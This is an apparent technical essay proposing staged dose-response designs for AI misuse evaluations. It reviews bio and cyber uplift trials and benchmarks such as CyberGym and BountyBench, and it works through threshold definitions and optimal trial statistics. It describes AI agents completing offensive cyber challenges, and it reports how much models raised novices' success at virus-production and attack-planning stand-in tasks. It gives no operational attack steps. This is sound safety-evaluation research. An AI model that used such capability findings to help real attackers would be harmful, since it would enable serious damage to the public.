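# Staged dose-response designs for finding the level at which AI misuse risk rises

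## What the evaluation tries to find, and why trials are few

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI system would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a dangerous biological agent. Evaluators can't let participants carry out the harmful act, so they give people or AI agents a safer substitute task and count the successes. A dose-response experiment, a standard tool of toxicology, measures how the chance of an outcome changes with the amount of whatever causes it. In a staged dose-response design, the experimenter runs the trials in batches and uses the results of earlier batches to choose the amounts for the next. Such designs suit problems where each trial is expensive and nobody knows beforehand which amounts matter. Toxicologists and munitions testers have long relied on them, but no published misuse evaluation appears to have used one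 yet, so their use on AI systems is still a proposal.

An AI system may be harmless at one level of help and dangerous at another. A novice who gets answers to a few general questions may still fail at a task, but might succeed if the same model troubleshoots every step for weeks. Somewhere between these two levels, the chance of success begins to rise. Similarly, people using a given model may manage an easy task, fail at a very hard one, and start to fail somewhere in between. Someone deciding which forms of access need safeguards wants to know where these changes happen. But each trial may take weeks of a person's time, or a long run by an agent (an AI system that carries out many actions on its own), so the evaluator can run only a limited number.

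Pharmacologists faced this problem a century ago. In 1927 J. W. Trevan proposed comparing poisons by the dose that kills half of a group of animals, because the dose that kills a single animal varies too much between animals. In the 1930s Chester Bliss worked out how to fit a whole curve to the number killed at each dose. Explosives researchers in the Second World War had the same kind of data. Their dose was the height from which a weight fell on a sample, and each sample yielded only one result, exploding or not.

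### The dose-response curve

The dose, or level, is the quantity that the evaluator varies between trials, such as the amount of help or the difficulty of the task. The response is what the evaluator records in a trial, usually success or failure. The dose-response curve gives the probability of success at each level. The evaluator fixes a target in advance, either a probability of success or an increase over the control group, and the threshold is the level at which the curve reaches that target. ED50 ("effective dose, 50%") is the level at which half of trials succeed, and ED20 is the level at which a fifth do.

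The most common formula for the curve is the logistic one:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − μ)))

Here x is the level, p(x) the probability of success, μ the ED50 and β the slope. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and their logarithm is β(x − μ), which is linear in x. The slope is therefore the change in log-odds when the level rises by one unit. The probability of success is q at the level x = μ + ln(q / (1 − q)) / β.

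Suppose an evaluator measures help on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 10 (full access), and the true curve has an ED50 of 6 and a slope of 1. Each extra unit of help then multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

| Level of help | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

The ED20 is 6 + ln(0.25), or about 4.6. If difficulty is the dose instead, the slope is negative, but the ED20 is calculated the same way.

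The choice of levels strongly affects whether the evaluator can detect a real difference. Suppose the evaluator can run a hundred trials and puts fifty at level 0 and fifty at level 2. The true probabilities of success differ sevenfold, but the expected total is about one success, and the chance of seeing none is about 36%. Fifty trials each at levels 4 and 6 would yield about 6 and 25 successes, a difference that is easy to detect. Statisticians speak of a floor effect when success is so rare in every group that a real difference is hidden, and of a ceiling effect when nearly everyone succeeds. In both cases, the trials were run at levels where the curve is flat.

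### Uplift trials as experiments with two doses

Most of the direct evidence on misuse comes from human uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, define these as studies of how much access to an AI system changes human performance on a task, relative to a control group. They interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies. All but one of the studies were randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a language model, and the median study had 110 participants.

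In dose-response terms, such a trial has only two levels, no AI and full access. This design is sensible for testing whether access helps at all, but it tells an evaluator much less about where the help starts to matter. The curve above has an ED20 of 4.6, while a steeper curve with an ED50 of 3 and a slope of 2 would have an ED20 of about 2.3. In a trial with twenty people at level 0 and twenty at level 10, the most likely result under either curve is that nobody succeeds without AI and everybody succeeds with it. The evaluator would see clear uplift but still not know whether danger begins at a quarter of full access or at nearly half.

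The two levels also don't mark the bottom and top of the scale as clearly as their names suggest. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 with science and programming experience each worked under one condition. Overall, access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; the ratio of the accuracies is nearer 3.5.) But on one task set, where the researchers had given every participant the key published paper, the control group scored 0.58 and the group with models scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having this paper removed the need for a search that a model would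 have helped with. If so, the control group was not really at level zero. The group with models was not at the top of the scale either, since the models alone often beat the novices using them.

### What a trial costs

The largest laboratory trial shows how much time these studies can take. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of three companies. From June to August 2025, they worked independently on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The schedule had 39 four-hour sessions, so a participant could spend 156 hours producing one yes-or-no result on the main outcome.

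METR (2026), which tests AI systems and had a researcher on the team, put the cost at $1.9 million and said the work took four people more than a year. During the study, companies launched four new frontier models. The cost was about $12,400 per participant, but this average is somewhat misleading because most of the costs are fixed. METR notes that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. The same should be true of adding an intermediate level of help. Running the trial in stages costs more, because the laboratory has to be kept ready while later participants wait for the earlier results.

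Agents can be far cheaper to test than people. If a run takes an hour and costs a few dollars, an evaluator can test every level many times and has little need for a clever design. Placing trials carefully across levels matters when the participants are human, or when agent runs are long enough to be expensive.

### Trials on the flat parts of the curve

Active Site's main result was a floor effect. The core sequence of three tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The team had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, at which about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the control group's actual rate, the chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds was about 36%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes a doubling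 of the success rate, so the result does not establish that models made no difference.

One of the three core tasks, growing cells in culture, was much easier than the team expected: 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). So even after pilot tests and consultation with experts, the planners of a single trial underestimated the difficulty of some tasks and overestimated that of another. Forecasters surveyed separately also overestimated overall completion, predicting 27% with models and 12% without. I think this kind of error is too common to avoid by asking more experts, and it is the main reason to let a first batch of trials correct the guess.

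The small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory nearly had the opposite problem, a task too easy to show uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees without laboratory experience a routine three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's reasoning model ChatGPT o1 and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After seeing the control group get through most of the work, Romero-Severson and colleagues advised choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for uplift to show. Active Site's core sequence met that criterion almost perfectly, but it was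 too hard for the group with models as well. Evaluators need a task on which the two groups differ, and they cannot identify one by looking at the control group alone.

RAND's cyber trial shows the same thing, with difficulty as the dose. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers assigned half of 157 participants to work with AI and half without, and gave them three simulated attacks of different difficulty. On the easiest, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. On the harder attacks, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. Those results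 set a useful upper limit on how much 2025 chatbots could help such people. They reveal almost nothing about where the benefit of AI grew or faded between the easy attack and the harder ones, because no one ran a trial at the difficulties in between.

A few months later the same challenges had moved from one flat part of the curve to the other. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. Something similar may hold in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the notebooks of Active Site's participants for one task that requires a choice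 at the computer before the work by hand. In the original coding, 56 people in the group with models had chosen correctly. In the new coding, only 29 had used both a choice and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the failures followed wrong advice from the models, of a kind that 2026 models no longer give.

When few participants finish a task, recording partial progress still provides some information. In Active Site's trial, participants with models were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and Aguirre and colleagues found the largest gains for novices in the opening questions of each attack. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller cyber study with 38 novices and 101 attempts, found that the assisted group got about 0.9 steps further than the group with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). However, the harm comes from finishing, and an extra early step may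 not bring anyone closer to that.

### Thresholds in words and thresholds on a scale

The large AI companies' safety frameworks tie a model's release to risk thresholds, which are mostly descriptions of capabilities. For example, Anthropic distinguishes "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, from "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities and did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In August 2026 Anthropic stated that another model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. None of these descriptions specifies a level of help or a success rate, so an evaluator has to translate each one into a stand-in task and a number.

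A trial from Amazon shows how much of that work can be done in advance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a pre-release model or only public tools. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. Before looking at results, the researchers defined material uplift as a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of a measure's range, both for plans written from scratch with the model and for existing plans revised with it. They found material uplift only in the radiological domain, and a retest after Amazon changed the model and its filters no longer exceeded the limits. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' projections. The limits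 also apply only to the response, so they don't establish how much help it takes to produce a gain that is too large.

Two recent studies go beyond comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot, unrelated to misuse, in which participants worked for eight hours with either an older or a newer model. Those with the newer model matched the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models through simulated attacks of 32 and 7 steps with different computing budgets. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau in the range tested. The computing budget is a dose in the full sense because the evaluator can set it to any value and raise it gradually, whereas there is no ready-made scale for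 the help an AI gives a person.

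## Choosing what to vary and what counts as the threshold

To draw a dose-response curve for AI help, an evaluator has to choose one quantity to vary, hold the others fixed, and decide which point on the curve counts as the threshold. The right quantity depends partly on who will use the result. A company can limit how long someone has access to a model, so it could use a threshold measured in hours to set a rule about access. It can't change an attacker's skill, so it would use a skill threshold mainly to decide which users to worry about.

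Five quantities are plausible doses.

| Dose | One unit | Spacing of the levels | Can the evaluator set it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given to an agent | One more hint or document | Ordered only | Yes |
| Hours of access | One hour, or one doubling | Even in time | Yes |
| The user's skill | One grade | Ordered only | Only by recruiting |
| Time a human expert needs | One minute, or one doubling | Even in time, perhaps not in difficulty | By choosing tasks |
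| Capability of the model | One benchmark point, or one model generation | Ordered at best | By choosing among existing models |

### What one unit means

Hours of access have a natural unit and a true zero, but the eighth hour may help much less than the first. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents improve with the logarithm of their computing budget, which suggests measuring access in doublings, so that 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours are evenly spaced. Zero has no logarithm, so the formula has to include the control group separately, as the curve's lower limit. The evaluator also needs to separate hours of access from hours of work. If one group works with a model for two hours and another for eight, the second group gets more practice as well as more help. A cleaner design gives everyone eight hours of work and varies how many of those hours include access to the model.

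Skill is harder to measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers on RAND's scale from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of leading states). It lists budgets of up to $1,000 for OC1, about $10,000 for OC2 and up to $1 million for OC3, so the budget rises tenfold at the first step and a hundredfold at the second. Evaluators also can't assign skill at random, so skilled participants may do better for other reasons, such as motivation. Fitting a separate curve for each skill group is usually better than treating skill as the dose.

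The time a human expert needs for a task measures its difficulty, so success falls as that time rises. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 computer-security exercises, includes the time the fastest human team took on each. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a study of expert judgement, used five of these exercises, with times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. Numbering them from 1 to 5 would treat the steps between them as equal, although the time doubles 2.6 times over the first step and only 0.4 times over the last. Counting doublings avoids this, and METR's time horizons, which describe an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, use the same kind of scale. But a doubling of time need not be a constant step in difficulty. The experts in the study noted that some exercises take long because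 they are tedious, and others because they depend on a small piece of specialised knowledge.

Model capability is the least convenient dose to vary, because the evaluator can only use models that exist, and those models differ in several ways at once. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the same set of software vulnerabilities. The best model solved 17.9% of the tasks, but 27.2% were solved by at least one model. Weaker models solved many tasks that the best one failed, so no single ranking of the models holds for every task. Unless the question is about successive models, an evaluator does better to pick one model and vary something else.

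### What arbitrary spacing does to a fitted slope

Numbering four levels 0, 10, 20 and 30 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the slope ten times smaller and the ED50 ten times larger. This is harmless because both ED50s describe the same amount of help. But moving one level relative to the others can change the amount of help that the ED50 describes.

The numbers an evaluator assigns to the information levels can change the estimated threshold even when the trial results stay the same. Suppose an evaluator runs a hundred trials at each of three levels and sees 10, 20 and 80 successes. If the levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the best-fitting logistic curve has a slope of about 2.0 and an ED20 (the level at which the curve predicts 20% success) of 0.75. This is below the middle level, where exactly 20% of trials succeeded. If the middle level is numbered 0.45 instead, the curve passes through all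 three points, the slope is 1.8, and the ED20 falls on the middle level.

When levels are only ordered, a fitted slope depends on the numbers assigned to them as well as on the system. The evaluator can still say which two levels the threshold lies between, as long as success never falls when help increases. Anyone who wants a more exact figure should choose the numbering before the trials and check whether the conclusion holds under another reasonable numbering.

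### CyberGym and BountyBench as ladders of information

Two cyber benchmarks already vary information in steps. CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws, since repaired, in 188 open-source projects. The agent must produce a test input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one, so a computer can score every attempt. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in 25 systems, for which organisations had paid the finders between $10 and $30,485.

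| Step | CyberGym | BountyBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code | The code and a running copy of the system |
| 1 | Adds a short description of the flaw | Adds the general category of weakness |
| 2 | Adds a record of where the program crashes | Adds the title of the original report |
| 3 | Adds the repair and the repaired code | Adds the full report |

Each step keeps the information from the step before, so the order of the steps is clear, but their sizes are not. In 2025, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of CyberGym tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, so the description multiplied its odds of success by about 2.8. On BountyBench, with up to three attempts per task, OpenAI's Codex agent with the o3 model succeeded on 12.5% of tasks with the least information and 47.5% with the most. A simpler agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 5% to 67.5%. These gains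 multiply the odds by an average of 1.9 and 3.4 per step, respectively. These averages shouldn't be compared with the 2.8 from CyberGym, because a step there adds a different piece of information.

Both ladders also have a problem with how they measure the response. On the lower steps of BountyBench, an agent can succeed with any of the flaws recorded for the system, but at the top it has to produce a specified effect using a particular flaw. The difference between bottom and top therefore reflects a change of task as well as more help. In CyberGym the rule for success stays the same, but at level 0 the agent can look for any flaw and gets credit only for the intended one. While trying to reproduce known flaws, Wang and colleagues' agents exposed about ten previously unreported ones, and the scoring rule counted those attempts as failures. An evaluator concerned with misuse would probably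 want to count them as successes.

The 2025 scores are out of date. The best result in the original CyberGym study was 22.0%, for GPT-5 on a random subset of 300 tasks. Tech Jack Solutions' leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1% on all 1,507 tasks with one attempt each, and credits the figure to Anthropic's April 2026 system card. The gap between the two scores is only approximate because the task sets differed. Still, for a model this strong, level 1 is close to the upper flat part of the curve, so most of the rise must occur below level 1.

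Zhang and colleagues expected the steps with less information to become the useful ones as agents improved. An evaluator could therefore add a step between CyberGym's levels 0 and 1 that gives the agent the category of weakness, as BountyBench does. But fewer than 1,000 such categories exist, so an agent with a large enough budget could try them all. Because computing power can replace this hint, anyone who varies the information has to keep the budget fixed.

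### Three definitions of the threshold

Some people succeed without any AI, so the curve needs a floor c:

p(x) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(x − μ)))

Here μ is the level at which success has risen halfway from the floor, c, to 100%. When c is zero, this is the logistic curve and μ is its ED50. An evaluator could define the threshold on this curve in three ways.

Under a fixed-probability definition, the threshold is the lowest level x at which p(x) reaches a chosen probability q. For any q above the floor c, x = μ + ln((q − c) / (1 − q)) / β.

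**A fixed gain over the control.** The threshold is the lowest level at which p(x) reaches p(0) + Δ, where Δ is the smallest gain that matters. The formula is the same as before, with p(0) + Δ in place of q.

The **bend** threshold is the level at which the curve turns upward most sharply (more exactly, where its second derivative is largest). For this curve, that is x = μ − ln(2 + √3) / β, or about μ − 1.32 / β.

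The fixed gain comes from drug trials, where statisticians call the dose that achieves it the minimum effective dose. *Response-Adaptive Dose-Finding Under Model Uncertainty* (Bornkamp, Bretz and colleagues, 2011) defines this as the smallest dose that improves on a placebo by a clinically relevant amount. Its example is an asthma drug tested at doses up to 50, for which the relevant gain was 200 ml in a measure of lung function. Before the trial, the clinical team considered five dose-response curves plausible. The minimum effective dose was 5.2 under one curve and 42.3 under another, so agreeing on the gain was not enough to locate the dose. There may also be no dose that produces the required gain. In a misuse evaluation, that would be useful to know because it would mean that even the highest level of help tested stayed below the limit.

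The three definitions can give quite different levels. For example, on the scale from 0 to 10, let μ = 6 and β = 1, with 15% of people succeeding without AI. For a fixed probability of 20%, (0.20 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.20) is 0.0625, whose natural logarithm is −2.8, so the threshold is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2. For a gain of ten percentage points, the target is about 25.2% and the threshold is 4.0. The bend is at 4.7. The table repeats the calculation for an easier and a harder task.

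| Success without AI | 20% success | Gain of 10 points | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 15% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 25% | Passed without AI | 4.1 | 4.7 |

The fixed-probability threshold is the most sensitive to the choice of task. If a quarter of people succeed unaided, a 20% threshold can't be used to measure the AI's effect. The fixed-gain threshold hardly changes with the task, because it subtracts the unaided success rate. The bend doesn't change at all, but this advantage is limited because, on a logistic curve with no floor, the bend always falls at 21% success and is therefore equivalent to a fixed-probability threshold with q = 21%.

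The bend also depends on the scale of the dose axis. Suppose the chance of success after h hours of access is h / (h + 8). The ED20 is two hours, whether the evaluator plots hours or their logarithms. Plotted against the logarithm, the curve is logistic and bends upward most sharply at about 2.1 hours. Plotted against hours, it is steepest at the start and flattens from there, so it has no upward bend. Because changing the scale can remove the bend, it is a poor basis for a rule about access.

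The fixed gain best fits the main question in most misuse evaluations, which is how much the AI adds. However, any error in the control rate carries over to the threshold. With 20 control participants and a true rate of 15%, the standard error is 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10-point gain the evaluator is looking for. A fixed probability avoids this problem and is the practical choice when an agent works alone and there is no natural control.

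The gain should refer to the true curve, not to a test result. Amazon's definition of material uplift, for example, required statistical significance as well as a minimum gain. That is reasonable for a single comparison between two groups, but if an evaluator used it to find the level at which risk rises, the threshold would tend to fall as the number of trials rose, because larger groups make smaller gains significant.

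### From a test level to real risk

None of these definitions settles how large a gain is dangerous. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, offer a way to connect the test with harm. They split a type of attack into steps and estimate the expected yearly damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that all steps succeed × damage per success

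They first estimate these quantities for a world without AI. Then they show experts about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve, meaning that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on all easier ones. The experts then estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that model would be to complete a given step. Joining the answers gives a curve relating benchmark level to the probability of completing the step.

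In principle, an evaluator could use this method to derive a threshold from a limit on risk. Suppose a step succeeds 25% of the time without AI, and a regulator would tolerate a 40% rise in expected damage. If AI affects only this step, the highest tolerable probability of success is 35%. The evaluator can then use the experts' curve to find which benchmark task corresponds to 35%.

The pilot study by Murray and colleagues contains enough data to try this out. The step it examined was a criminal group creating malware, with a baseline probability of 25%. Experts judged five Cybench exercises in a two-hour online workshop, and seven experts answered every question. They put the probability at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. But they had discussed the exercises in two separate groups, which disagreed about where the probability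 rises. In one group, the final estimates averaged 28% for the 7-minute exercise and over 40% for the 42-minute one, so the ten-point threshold lies between them. In the other group, the average was still only 33% for the 244-minute exercise.

The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable model. The second group thought isolated exercises have little in common with the messy work of a real operation. More benchmark runs wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it had little to do with measuring the models. The experts also asked how long the criminals would have and how well they could use a language model. These are two of the other possible doses, and the question hadn't specified either.

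The assumption that a model solves every task up to some level, and few beyond it, is also doubtful. Murray and colleagues, who applied the method to nine cyber scenarios, needed a single level for the best agent then on BountyBench. In their ranking of 47 tasks by difficulty, the agent had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added these ranks to get 113, found that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had solved only two of those fourteen, along with three much harder tasks. Counting the solved tasks would have put it at level 5, and using the hardest solved task would have put it at level 41. The agent also had three attempts per task, which is a looser standard than nine successes in ten.

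For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from a language model simulating five different experts. On the one scenario that human experts also judged, the simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average, which is encouraging for an evaluator who only needs the probability of a step. But the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large, mostly because the two groups disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. In two scenarios, the estimates implied that current AI reduces the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrower ranges of uncertainty, so the result is weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers.

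There is some evidence that expert review catches errors. When the developers of the method falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, the expert reviewing them objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, and he was judging attacks without AI, for which historical data exist. Nobody has comparable data for checking the estimates of what AI adds.

AI models have also reached the top of the scale. According to AI World, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it attempted on the first try, and Anthropic had already declared the benchmark saturated for an earlier model. The pilot's highest estimate, 40–65%, would now apply to every model that solves all of Cybench, however much those models differ in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that many of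 the benchmarks used to compare them were too close to saturation to show the difference.

Given these problems, the link is too weak to certify that a test level is safe, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The link is more useful for planning. Splitting an attack into steps helps an evaluator choose which step to imitate, and the multiplication shows how large a gain in that step would matter. The experts' curve can provide a first guess about where to run trials. Murray and colleagues propose registering their models' predictions before uplift studies begin, so that the results can prove the predictions wrong. A trial at several levels could also check their predictions of where success begins to rise.

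## Where to put the trials if the curve were known

Evaluators run trials because they don't know the dose-response curve. Working out where the trials would go if the curve were known shows the best precision they could get from a given number of trials, and which wrong guesses about the curve would matter most.

### Why a trial teaches most when its outcome is uncertain

Trials on the flat parts of the curve reveal little, because nearly all of them have the same outcome. Statisticians measure how much a trial reveals by its Fisher information, which is larger when the result better distinguishes between nearby values of the unknown quantity.

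For a single success-or-failure trial the derivation is short. Let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, let p be the probability of success, and let η be the log-odds. The logarithm of the probability of the observed result is

yη − ln(1 + exp(η))

The derivative of this with respect to η is y − p. Fisher information is the variance of that derivative. Since p is fixed, this equals the variance of y, which is p(1 − p).

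| Probability of success | Information in one trial | Trials needed to match one trial at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 25 |

The noisiest outcomes are the most informative because the signal is also strongest there. The signal is the rate at which the probability of success changes as the level rises, βp(1 − p). Information about the curve's position is the square of this signal divided by the noise, p(1 − p), which gives β²p(1 − p). On the flat parts of the curve the noise shrinks, but the squared signal shrinks faster.

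As a rule of thumb, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) suggests testing at levels where the probability of success is between 15% and 85%. The success rate on the core sequence in Active Site's trial was about 6%, so each participant contributed less than a quarter of the information that a participant with a 50% chance of success would have.

Developers of AI benchmarks already use the same quantity to reduce the number of test questions they need. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) estimates a model's ability, asks the question that gives the most information at that estimate, and then updates the estimate. In practice, these are questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the pass rate on questions chosen this way may differ from the pass rate on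 the whole benchmark. The same applies to misuse trials. If an evaluator places trials well, perhaps half of the participants will succeed, but that figure reflects the choice of levels and shouldn't be reported as a measure of the system's danger.

### Forty trials on a known curve

The logistic curve has two unknown numbers, the ED50 μ and the slope β, so the information takes the form of a two-by-two matrix. Three sums over all the trials are enough to fill it in:

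A = Σ p(1 − p)

B = Σ p(1 − p)(x − μ)

C = Σ p(1 − p)(x − μ)²

| | ED50 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| **ED50** | β²A | −βB |
| **Slope** | −βB | C |

Inverting this matrix gives the approximate variances of the two estimates. If the levels lie symmetrically around the ED50, B is zero, and the standard errors are 1/(β√A) for the ED50 and 1/√C for the slope. Trials near the ED50 make A large, but C grows only if some trials are further away.

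A D-optimal design makes the determinant of the matrix, β²(AC − B²), as large as possible, which gives the smallest joint confidence region for the two numbers. A c-optimal design minimises the variance of one chosen quantity, such as the ED50 or the ED10. Biedermann, Dette and Zhu, in *Compound Optimal Designs for Percentile Estimation in Dose-Response Models*, give the variance for any such quantile. For a symmetric design and a target probability q, it reduces to

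variance of ED50 + (L² / β⁴) × variance of slope, where L = ln(q / (1 − q))

Now suppose the levels run from 0 to 10, the ED50 is 5, the slope is 1, and the evaluator can afford 40 trials.

Putting all 40 trials at level 5 gives A = 40 × 0.25 = 10, so the standard error of the ED50 is 1/√10, or about 0.32. No other design estimates the ED50 more precisely, but the figure is only a benchmark. Benda, Bürkner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Adaptive designs for quantal dose-response experiments with false answers* that nobody can use this design, because it requires knowing the ED50 beforehand. It also requires knowing the slope. If 24 of the 40 trials succeed, the observed log-odds are 0.41, which puts the ED50 at about 4.6 if the slope is 1 and at 4.2 if the slope is 0.5. Since C is zero, we can't tell from the data which slope is right, and we can't estimate the ED10.

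To estimate the slope as well, the evaluator needs at least two levels. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews a proof that no design has a larger determinant than the best symmetric pair of levels with half the trials at each. The evaluator then only has to choose the distance between the levels. If each lies d/β from the ED50, the determinant is largest when d × p(1 − p) is largest. Moving the levels further apart improves the slope estimate until the outcomes become too predictable. The determinant is largest at d = 1.5434, where the probabilities of success are 17.6% and 82.4%.

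In the example, the D-optimal levels are therefore 3.46 and 6.54. Each trial carries 0.145 units of information, so A = 5.80 and C = 13.8. The standard error is 0.42 for the ED50 and 0.27 for the slope. For the ED10, L is −2.197 and the standard error is √(0.172 + 4.83 × 0.0724) = 0.72.

An evaluator with no view about the curve might instead spread the trials over the eleven whole-number levels from 0 to 10, averaging 3.6 trials per level. Most of the trials at the ends add little information, and the standard errors rise to 0.53 for the ED50 and 0.85 for the ED10.

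| Design with 40 trials | ED50 | ED20 | ED10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at level 5 | 0.32 (slope known) | No estimate | No estimate |
| D-optimal pair, 3.46 and 6.54 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The even spread would need about 58 trials to match the D-optimal pair's joint precision on both numbers. That is a real loss, but perhaps smaller than expected for a design that uses no knowledge of the curve.

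With only two levels and two unknown numbers, an S-shaped curve will pass exactly through both observed success rates whatever the true shape is, so the evaluator can't use the data to check the logistic formula. The calculated levels may also fall off the scale. If the ED50 were 1, the lower level would be −0.54, but the amount of help can't be negative. The evaluator would then use the control group as the lower level, and the best upper level would move from 2.54 to about 2.8.

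### Why low probabilities cost more

The ED50, the level at which an attacker is as likely to succeed as to fail, is the easiest quantile to estimate, but it is seldom the one a safety evaluator wants to know. For a severe harm, a much smaller chance of success is already too high. Several people may also try, or one person may try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

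Toxicologists are also interested in the bottom of the curve, because they want to set doses that are safe for nearly everyone. Dette, Pepelyshev and Wong (2009), in *Optimal designs for dose-finding experiments in toxicity studies*, give 1% and 5% as typical targets for excess risk, which is the share of animals that respond to the dose among those that would not have responded without it.

Estimating a low quantile takes more trials than estimating the ED50 because an error in the slope matters more farther from the ED50. An evaluator testing at the D-optimal pair needs 40 trials for a standard error of 0.42 on the ED50. The same precision takes about 72 trials for the ED20, 121 for the ED10 and nearly 400 for the ED1. The ED1 figure is optimistic because it depends on the logistic formula holding far below the lowest level tested.

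The true ED10 in the example is 2.8. With 40 trials at the D-optimal pair, a typical 95% interval would run from about 1.4 to 4.2. The chance of success is 3% at the lower end and 31% at the upper end, so a policy that allowed help up to the estimated ED10 could easily permit much more risk than intended. The lower end of the interval would be a safer limit.

The evaluator can estimate the low quantile more precisely by designing for it directly. For a logistic curve, the c-optimal design for any quantile between about the ED8 and the ED92 puts every trial at that quantile. This would give a standard error of 0.40 for the ED20 or 0.53 for the ED10. But the slope again can't be estimated from trials at one level, so a workable plan needs a second level. Putting 31 trials at level 3 and 9 at level 5 gives standard errors of 0.44 for the ED20 and 0.61 for the ED10, both better than with the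 D-optimal pair. This plan estimates the ED50 less precisely, with a standard error of 0.67, but the evaluator may not care about that.

Some evidence for this approach comes from the testing of explosive components, such as the igniters in car airbags. In the simulations in Neyer's *Comparison of the Neyer D-Optimal and 3pod Sensitivity Test Designs*, a c-optimal approach estimated extreme quantiles with smaller errors than the other designs studied. Neyer has an interest in the result, since his company sells the software that uses the approach.

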